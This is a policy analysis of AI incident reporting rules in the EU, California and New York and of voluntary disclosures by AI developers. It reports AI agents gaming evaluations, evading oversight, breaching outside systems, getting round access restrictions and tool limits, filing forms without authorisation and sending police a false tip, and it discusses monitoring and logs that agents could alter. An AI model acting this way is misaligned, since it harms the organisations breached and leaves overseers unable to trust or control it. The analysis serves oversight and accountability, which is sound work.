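The code's deadlines bind only the companies that have signed it. For other companies, Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. High-risk systems have their own deadlines under Article 73, which BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* lists as two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

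### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Most of these deadlines will pass before anyone knows why the model failed. By March 4, the developer in the factory case may know that a worker died and that its model was running the vents, but not whether the model misread a sensor, received a garbled order, or interpreted the order correctly but did not follow it.

An early report is still useful because the authorities can warn other factories that may be running the same model. But early accounts are often wrong, and the engineers who have to write them are also trying to stop the problem from recurring. A developer that expects a lawsuit will also be tempted to write as little as it can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice of information that the recipient can act on. These two aims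 conflict in the first few days, because the fastest notice contains the least usable information.

The EU code deals with this by splitting the report into stages. The initial report covers what happened and what the developer is doing about it, and the analysis of the cause can come later. If the developer lacks some information, it records that in the report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the developer in the factory case filed on March 11, its first update would be due by April 8. If it resolved the incident on June 1, its final report would be due by July 31.

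The code also requires a developer to report once it knows that its model was involved, even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that the model led to the harm.

The developer largely decides when an incident is over. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats an incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The definition doesn't require anyone to check that those measures work.

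California and New York don't require a follow-up report. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended one. Either state's only account of a death could therefore be a guess made after three days or two weeks.

### The contents of a report

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the nine items in the code. Ten months earlier, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposed a standard set of contents for mandatory reports in any sector, drawing on existing AI incident databases and on reporting in transportation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The state forms cover much less than either the template or the proposal.

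| Subject | California and New York | EU code and template | Dixon and Frase's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Date | Start and end dates | Start and end dates, location |
| Event | A short, plain statement, with the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | The chain of events that led to it | Whether it was a harm event or a near miss, the sector, and the system's purpose |
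| Harm | No separate field | The harm and who suffered it | Seven types of harm, and the people affected |
| Severity | No separate field | No separate field | Seven factors, including how many people were exposed, for how long, and whether the harm can be undone |
| Model | Whether the incident was associated with internal use | Which model, and what evidence exists of its role | Documents describing the system, the model and its data |
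| Cause | No separate field | A root cause analysis | Technical and other contributing factors, and the safeguards in place |
| Response | No separate field | What the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do | Mitigation, shutdown or other steps |
| Patterns | No separate field | Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Frequency, as one of the severity factors |

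The initial EU report must cover everything in that column except the root cause analysis and the patterns. The root cause analysis is the most demanding item because it must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. In the factory case, it would have to describe the sensor readings and orders the model received, the commands it sent to the vents, and why staff couldn't override the model.

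Dixon and Frase wanted their list to work for many kinds of AI. Their examples include a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is there, and a deepfake image of an explosion at a US government building that briefly moved the stock market. They kept the list simple because people are more likely to complete a simple form. Agencies could use multiple-choice questions for the type of harm and a box for a description, and members of the public would get a shorter version. The list also separates technical causes from human ones, such as misuse or weak governance, which would help investigators tell accidents from deliberate acts.

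That breadth makes reports easier to compare across sectors, but it has a drawback for frontier models. The technical documents on the list (system cards, model cards and datasheets) describe how a developer built and tested a system, but not what the system did on the day of the accident.

A developer may file three or more versions of the same report, but the EU template has no clear field for marking each one as initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out.

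### Preserving logs and tracing agents

None of these forms requires a developer to hand over its raw logs, which record what a model received, what it produced and which tools it used. Under the EU code, the developer describes the material that shows its model's involvement but keeps the material. Any later check on the report therefore depends on whether the developer still has those logs.

Logs matter more for AI agents than for most machines, because investigators often can't recreate the failure. The same model can respond differently to the same instruction, and the websites and files an agent used may have changed since. A useful log would record the exact model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, every command it sent and every reply it received. The agent should not be able to edit the log, since a model that deceives its developer could also alter the evidence.

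A recital in the code of practice states that relevant information is often "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so record-keeping has to start beforehand. The code requires developers to keep the documentation they gather for at least five years, but it does not specify which logs they have to create. California and New York also have a five-year rule, but it covers only the unredacted versions of documents that a developer publishes with redactions, so it would not preserve an agent's commands.

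GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Logging every step of every agent would be expensive, and the logs would contain a great deal of customers' private information. A legislature could instead require developers to keep complete logs for a short period and to stop deleting them as soon as they suspect an incident. But if an incident went unnoticed for longer than that, the relevant logs would already be deleted. This could easily happen if an agent quietly broke into another company.

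Logs also help establish whose agent did what, which GovAI calls "agent attribution". In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to models it was testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face could not tell whose models were behind the attack. The two companies could have matched their records much sooner if developers gave each of their agents an identifier that outsiders could recognize, or kept a searchable record of every outside system their agents contacted.

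Slow attribution also delays the report. The EU code's reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the days before OpenAI made the connection would not have counted. New York's can start earlier, but only once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices a problem immediately.

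The code partly compensates by requiring signatories to look for incidents. They must review sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems to them. California requires large developers to publish and follow a description of how they identify critical safety incidents, but each developer writes its own. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has proposed that the state also require developers to monitor their models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

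### Who may read a report

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which let anyone request an agency's documents. A journalist who asked either state for the factory report would probably get nothing. In the EU, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover information that developers send to the AI Office under the code.

Other parts of government may see the reports. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. Shared reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law, but a federal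 agency that received one would apply federal records law.

Neither state's law provides for sending a report to the victim or to other developers whose models might have the same weakness. Both states can designate a federal rule or guidance document that is at least as strict as their own rules, and a developer can then comply by following that. New York requires a copy of whatever the developer sends to federal authorities, but California does not, so California might not receive some reports.

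The public gets a summary at most. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly report containing anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent report starts in January 2028 and may also include recommended changes to the law. California's first report may contain very little because few events meet the state's threshold.

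Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies are involved. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for systemic risk. If a summary explains how one of those companies lost control of an agent, people in the industry will probably guess which company it was. The agency can prevent this by leaving out the details, but other developers would need those details to learn from the incident.

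There are good reasons for some secrecy. Engineers will write less if they expect their reports to be made public. A report explaining how a model escaped from its test environment could help attackers until every developer has fixed the weakness. Reports can also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or detects misuse. California's legislature formally justified the exemption on security grounds, saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

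But if reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer reported an incident, whether its account was accurate or whether the agency acted on it. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. State officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating, according to Fortune (2026). That dispute was about OpenAI's safety framework, and the public would know even less about one over a confidential incident report. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that the agents had breached.

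Employees can provide one check by revealing incidents that their company should have reported. California's whistleblower law protects covered employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about their concerns. The EU chapter's drafters asked the AI Office to set up a similar channel of its own. Whistleblowers take a considerable personal risk, so a reporting system shouldn't depend on them.

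The security argument for secrecy also gets weaker once developers have fixed a flaw, because an account of it is then much less useful to attackers. Yet neither state's exemption has an end date. A better rule would keep a report confidential until developers fix the flaw, then publish it without the trade secrets.

### Penalties and corrective plans

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act amendments, as published by the State Senate, set the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty in California, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but both states' penalty provisions name only large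 ones.

These are small amounts for the companies concerned. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $15 million for a company at the threshold, and would grow with its revenue. A state penalty might still matter because of the publicity, since the attorney general would have to bring a case in open court.

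The states penalize a developer for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. This encourages candid reporting only up to a point, because a developer can also be penalized for not following its own safety framework. Suppose the developer in the factory case had promised in its framework to test the model's response to emergency orders, and then skipped the test. An honest report, meant to help others learn from the incident, would also reveal that the developer had violated its framework. In New York, the office that receives the report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who could then sue.

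The state laws give developers some protection for honest mistakes. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer whose early explanation met that standard should therefore be safe from a fine if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

Correcting the underlying problem is mostly up to the developer. Agencies in both states must review developers' reports, but the reporting provisions do not require a corrective plan or a follow-up inspection. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can use these powers after a report but is not required to.

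GovAI wants developers to produce a plan for fixing each failure and regulators to check that they carry it out. It also wants regulators to make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The EU rules do not routinely require developers to share those lessons. In the factory case, other developers could learn from a short description of how the model ignored the order and which safeguard would have stopped it, without needing the name of the company or the factory.

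### Independent investigation

Developers usually investigate their own incidents. They have the logs and the expertise, but also an interest in what the investigation finds. GovAI describes the investigations that followed some recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, as voluntary and limited. These investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. GovAI recommends that the law require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. The EU rules do not require one.

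Dixon and Frase reach a similar conclusion because some facts are not apparent when a company files its report. The investigation agency they propose would uncover those facts. An outside investigator could also combine evidence that no single company holds. After the factory death, the developer would have the model's logs, the factory would have the sensor records, and the staff would remember what they told the model to do.

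The main obstacle to investigating incidents is a shortage of skilled investigators. Wei and Heim judged in 2025 that investigation and analysis of AI incidents were still immature. The EU chapter's drafters thought the AI Office was far too small even for its existing duties, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and paying technical staff much more. If a legislature orders investigations without funding investigators, the only account of an incident will still be the developer's.

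The investigators could be public or private. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, considered the same choice for safety tests before a model's release. It noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The argument seems at least as strong for investigations, because serious incidents are rare and a private firm would depend on the developers for most of its future work. As with voluntary reporting, keeping the investigators separate from the officials who impose fines would help.

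### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

If the factory worker's family sued, their lawyers would want to see the report, and exempting it from public-records requests probably wouldn't keep it out of court. The exemption lets an agency refuse a request from the public, but a plaintiff can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the company itself. SB 53 has no rule on whether a plaintiff can use an incident report as evidence, and it expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place. New York's RAISE Act does the same. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the act bars private suits only over violations of the act itself, so a family could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

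The state forms are short, but they require the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is legally awkward. For the factory death, the obvious answer is that the developer's model escaped control and caused a death. A plaintiff would otherwise have to prove that, possibly with expensive experts.

New York's law partly addresses this problem by preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says the governor tried to soften the "sting of liability" by letting companies qualify their responsibility. The developer could report the death and still maintain that the factory had wired the vents incorrectly. But the provision doesn't prevent the family's lawyers from reading the report to a jury.

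Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that this principle may not hold in practice. Under a similar approach in EU data-protection law, though, reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a sanction. If courts do respect the principle, a report can still damage a company even if it contains no admission of fault. If the root cause analysis shows that a safeguard failed and that earlier near misses had revealed the weakness, a plaintiff can argue negligence from those facts alone.

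As a result, lawyers will probably help write the reports. A company can answer the state questions in a few guarded sentences and have its lawyers direct the detailed investigation, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the findings confidential. This would be harder in the EU, where the final report must explain the incident's cause.

### Safe harbors and their limits

The safe harbors that GovAI wants to pilot are meant to encourage early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposes that regulation protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. This description comes from a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose researcher Asher Brass coauthored the paper.

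How much a safe harbor disadvantages other people depends on what it covers. The narrowest version could spare a developer a fine for a violation it reported itself. A safe harbor could also prevent plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. The broadest version could excuse the developer from paying for the harm, and then the worker's family would get no compensation from the developer because it had filed a report.

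The main objection to immunity is that it protects negligent companies along with honest ones. A developer could skip expensive safety tests, knowing that a prompt report would limit the consequences if something went wrong. This objection is convincing against immunity for the harm itself. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a proposed framework's other obligations. The objection is much weaker against a rule that protects only the report, because the developer would still have to pay if a plaintiff proved negligence from other evidence.

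Under the regulatory scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, a developer that reports in good faith gets the safe harbor, one that misreports negligently or deliberately faces legal sanctions, and approved auditors help detect misreporting. They also suggest removing developers' names from damaging information. For a voluntary scheme, they propose something like a bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. This would give developers a reason to keep reporting even when no law requires it, though the deposit would have to be very large to matter to the biggest developers.

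US aviation also sets conditions for protecting people who report, as the section on other industries explains. An AI law could similarly deny protection to a developer that reported late, hid evidence or knowingly took a serious risk.

Protecting the report but not the underlying evidence looks like the most promising compromise. The family in the factory case couldn't quote the developer's report in court, but they could still demand the model's logs, question the engineers and win compensation. This is fair only if the developer has kept the logs. If it had deleted them, the report might be the only record of what went wrong, and the safe harbor would keep it out of court. A legislature should therefore decide which logs developers must keep before it offers them a safe harbor, or at least do both in the same law.

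## What AI developers have disclosed without being compelled

No AI breakout of 2026 has clearly met the reporting threshold in US state law, yet the public knows about quite a few of them. Outsiders found some, and companies announced others, sometimes because a journalist had contacted them. Developers also exchange warnings privately, but outsiders can't tell how much they share.

### Public incident databases

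Three well-known databases collect AI incidents without needing developers' cooperation. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which gathers press reports and groups those about the same event. AIAAIC, an independent project that began in Britain, includes controversies as well as incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to scan the world's news and classify relevant stories. Volunteers and civil-society groups submit some cases to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, but all three rely mostly on journalism.

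Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase may mean that AI systems failed more often, that more people used them, or that reporters became more interested. Nobody knows how many failures went unreported, so nobody can calculate a rate.

A database built on news reports also can't record an event before a journalist hears of it. OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki as a message board in May 2026, but Reuters didn't report it until September 4. Near misses inside a company's test environment may never reach the press. The databases are better at recording harms with a visible victim, such as a wrongful arrest based on a mistaken face match. The company responsible has little reason to publicize such harms.

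### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
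- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, knowledge useful for biological weapons, or the ability to act autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as designing better tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum also had to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, since regulators may suspect collusion when competitors exchange information.

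Outsiders know very little about how companies use the agreement. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures. In a 2025 review of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute found that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not one of the six, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

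The agreement's categories don't fit the 2026 breakouts well. A model that escapes from a test demonstrates autonomy, which is a capability of concern. But the categories mostly cover what models can do and who might attack them, so a company could share a great deal under the agreement without mentioning that its own agents had broken into someone's server.

The Forum argues for keeping this kind of sharing separate from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. An incident report is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, and response is the urgent work of containing the damage. The Forum mainly worries that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a weakness triggers a legal duty to report it. It would therefore limit reporting duties to clearly defined events and leave most near misses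 and warning signs to voluntary sharing.

The worry about triggering legal duties is reasonable, but a legislature could address it by specifying that sharing a warning doesn't by itself start a reporting deadline. The worry doesn't justify keeping near-miss reports voluntary, and GovAI has proposed making them mandatory. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a regulator can't learn from a private exchange it isn't part of. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, which would help if governments received more than summaries.

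### The German wiki

The site, DseWiki, was a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used it to swap tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI used to evaluate them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits, while a later article gives roughly 18,000 posts.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, discovered the activity in late August while searching the open web for signs of AI agents acting without authorization. They had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

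*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes an episode that OpenAI confirmed on September 5, the day after Reuters reported it. People at the company had known for weeks, and unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying the employees' accusation about executives.

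OpenAI argued that the episode resembled cases of misalignment (behavior that departs from what people intended) that it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. The second point is fair, and no US law required disclosure. But after the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and the company didn't need an industry standard to answer them. Ryan says it refused to answer. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki when they received the letter.

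European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received OpenAI's report on the episode but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because a report filed before the Reuters story would suggest that the EU's mandate obtained information OpenAI was withholding from the public, while a later one would show only that OpenAI gave the regulator information that was already public.

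On September 16, twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned model behavior. It also released six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Outsiders can now judge OpenAI against the framework, although OpenAI wrote it and can change it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that expanding the existing laws to cover these events would be a more durable solution.

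### The visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic, by contrast, itself discovered that its models had submitted visa applications. A State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said that one was submitted in May and 19 in August. Anthropic found them in late September, told the department on October 8 and published an account the next day.

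That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), reports that Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the White House and every agency involved, but withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly because the organizations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

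In July, an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer.

In both cases, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the events. It told the organizations within about two weeks of discovering the events. California's deadline runs from discovery, so it would have made little difference even if the events had been reportable, and better monitoring would have helped much more.

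| Event | Who found it | Delay | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board, May and June | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | About four months from the start until the public knew | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI | A month from discovery until OpenAI told the government | The Australian government, through a general public inbox |
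| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Not disclosed in accounts of the episode | Nearly two months until Google told the public | The public, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | About five months from the first application until the public knew | The White House and the State Department |
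| An Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip, July | Anthropic | About two months until Anthropic detected it | The Philadelphia police |

The Australian and Google cases come from Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized for its handling of the Australian breach and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

The table can include only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to estimate reliably how often companies keep quiet. The "voluntary disclosure" in it covers very different behavior. Anthropic volunteered its account of the visa forms, while Google responded to a newspaper that already had the story.

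### How one disclosure led to others

On July 21, OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be contained. Anthropic urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Matias and Zhang also observe that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

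Anthropic already had the evidence in transcripts of what its models had done, but apparently hadn't searched them for this kind of event. It learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure. This may be the best argument for making incidents public, or at least for telling other developers quickly. A confidential report to a state agency would have alerted Anthropic only if the agency had passed the warning on.

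Anthropic's first search was incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it was wrong about which tests had internet access. It noticed the mistake in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. The transcripts that the search had left out contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

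Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that had them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

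The wider search is impressive, but a company looking for serious hacking can still miss other problems. Anthropic published those results on September 9 and found the visa applications and the false police tip later that month. Anthropic considers the later events much less severe, so they don't contradict its earlier conclusion. But that judgment is its own, and the Philadelphia police might consider a false murder tip more serious than Anthropic does. Relying on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models is also an obvious weakness, although no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts.

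### The White House demand

On October 9, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement addressed to the whole industry. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". President Trump had announced the task force, which uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean advanced AI, less than a week earlier.

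The statement's legal force is doubtful, although it is worded like a mandate. It cites no statute, and a task force ordinarily can't bind private companies just by announcing a duty. Curi and colleagues note that the statement doesn't specify any penalty or means of enforcement. It also doesn't define an incident or give a deadline more precise than "immediately". Read literally, it would require developers to report every successful jailbreak.

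The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. This is probably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of controls and audits. A company that promised to report incidents and then hid one would have broken its promise, but it isn't clear that anyone could enforce that promise in court.

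Developers may comply anyway. The task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, who together have many other ways to pressure an AI company. This kind of pressure can work quickly, but companies can't predict which events they will have to report, and the public doesn't know whether officials treat every company alike.

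In mid-October, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. According to Hoefer, developers would use it to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

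### The federal agencies' practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on October 16, a week after the demand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices start with preparing for an incident, and the last three are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

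A developer that followed the guidance would do much of the work before anything went wrong. It would:

- decide in advance what counts as an incident or near miss, and how to score its severity;
- run drills, including practice at reporting;
- set up a channel through which outsiders can report that its agents are causing trouble;
- work with independent auditors and evaluators.

The channel for outsiders could have helped in several of the 2026 cases, because someone who finds thousands of strange edits on a wiki needs to know whom to tell. The guidance also calls on developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs and analyze the root cause, as Hoefer describes. It provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies, so it invites reports of many events that state law doesn't cover.

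The guidance has two significant limits as a basis for reporting. First, NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale to future work, so companies could rate similar incidents differently. Second, the agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. They do this to distinguish an agent that exceeds its limits on its own from one that someone has manipulated. But the victim has the same problem in both cases, and investigators may need days to determine which occurred.

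Nobody can fine a company for ignoring voluntary guidance, but the guidance could still gain some legal force indirectly. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could cite the practices it describes as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. California and New York could also accept it in place of their own reporting rules, although a purely voluntary document seems poorly suited to that.

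### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

In 2023, leading AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

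These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company could guard its weights well without saying so, perhaps for security reasons. This matters less for incident reporting, since its purpose is disclosure. The scores also predate the 2026 breakouts, and companies under more pressure might now score higher.

In its 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the five had made related promises to governments, but about dangerous capabilities rather than incidents. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated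 and material risk to public safety.

Some companies disclosed more about misuse by their users. The institute listed eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025 about people who had misused its models, for example in covert propaganda campaigns, and two similar reports from Anthropic in 2025. These reports are useful, but they pose relatively little risk to a company's reputation, since the wrongdoer is someone else and the company can describe how it caught them. A company has much more reason to withhold a report that its own agents broke into a stranger's computer.

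### Speed, candor and selection

Voluntary disclosure can be faster than the law requires. OpenAI and Hugging Face told the public about their July incident within days, whereas California would have allowed 15 days for a confidential report. Voluntary disclosure can also be more candid. Anthropic admitted that its first search had missed an incident and explained why, which none of the state forms would have required. Companies can also disclose events that no legislature anticipated, such as AI agents using an abandoned wiki to help one another cheat, which few people were worried about when California wrote its law in 2025.

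Voluntary disclosure has real advantages, even though some companies behaved badly. Most of what outsiders know about the breakouts comes from disclosures that US law didn't require. A badly designed mandate could leave outsiders knowing less if lawyers responded by limiting every public statement to the legal minimum.

The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses what to reveal. Stan argues that OpenAI disclosed categories of risk while withholding specific instances. It told the public that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight, but not that its agents had spent two months on a German wiki doing something similar. A general warning like this is accurate and makes a company look responsible, but other developers can't get the details they need from it to check their own systems, and the wiki's owner can't learn from it what happened there.

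Selection also makes the disclosures hard to compare. Anthropic has described more than a handful of incidents after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that has disclosed none may have safer models, or it may not have looked. Customers and investors who simply counted disclosures would penalize the company that searched hardest.

That penalty is probably greatest for the first company to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach brought questions from Congress and an EU inquiry. When Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House task force called the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent" and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Officials had some grounds to complain about the delay, but Anthropic had volunteered the information, and other companies will have noticed how the government responded.

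The penalty didn't stop disclosures altogether. Curi and colleagues observed in October that developers had been posting more often about their models' misbehavior in recent weeks. After OpenAI disclosed first, other companies that did so stood out less, and staying silent had become riskier because outsiders were now looking for misbehavior too. Anthropic also had reason to disclose because it filed that month to sell shares to the public and would have to describe significant risks to investors.

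A duty that applied to every frontier developer would reduce the penalty for disclosing first, because competitors would have to report as well. It wouldn't help much if companies could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so it would need to require them to monitor agents and search past records. Matias and Zhang also recommend stronger conflict-of-interest rules and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, because they think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. Companies could still publish more than the law required, and the public would have a better idea of what they were leaving out.

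## What mandatory and voluntary reporting have achieved in other industries

Several industries have run reporting schemes for decades, and researchers have studied what share of events people report, how much a reader can learn from the reports, and whether reporting improves safety. People have reported a larger share of events under some voluntary schemes than under some mandatory ones.

### How many events people report

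Researchers can judge a reporting scheme's coverage only by comparing its reports with a separate count of events that doesn't depend on people reporting them.

Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, are among the best-studied cases. Pilots, airlines and airports report them voluntarily to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the mid-1990s, records from one airport in New York and one in Hawaii suggested that less than 20% of known strikes reached the FAA's database. *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) estimated that about 39% of strikes at airports certified for passenger flights reached it in 2004–2008.

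Dolbeer got that figure from 27 airports with well-established wildlife programs. The estimate assumes that these airports reported nearly every strike, and that other airports had as many strikes per flight but reported fewer. The second assumption is shaky, because an airport with a lot of birds has more reason to set up a wildlife program. If the other airports had fewer strikes, they reported a larger share of them than 39% suggests.

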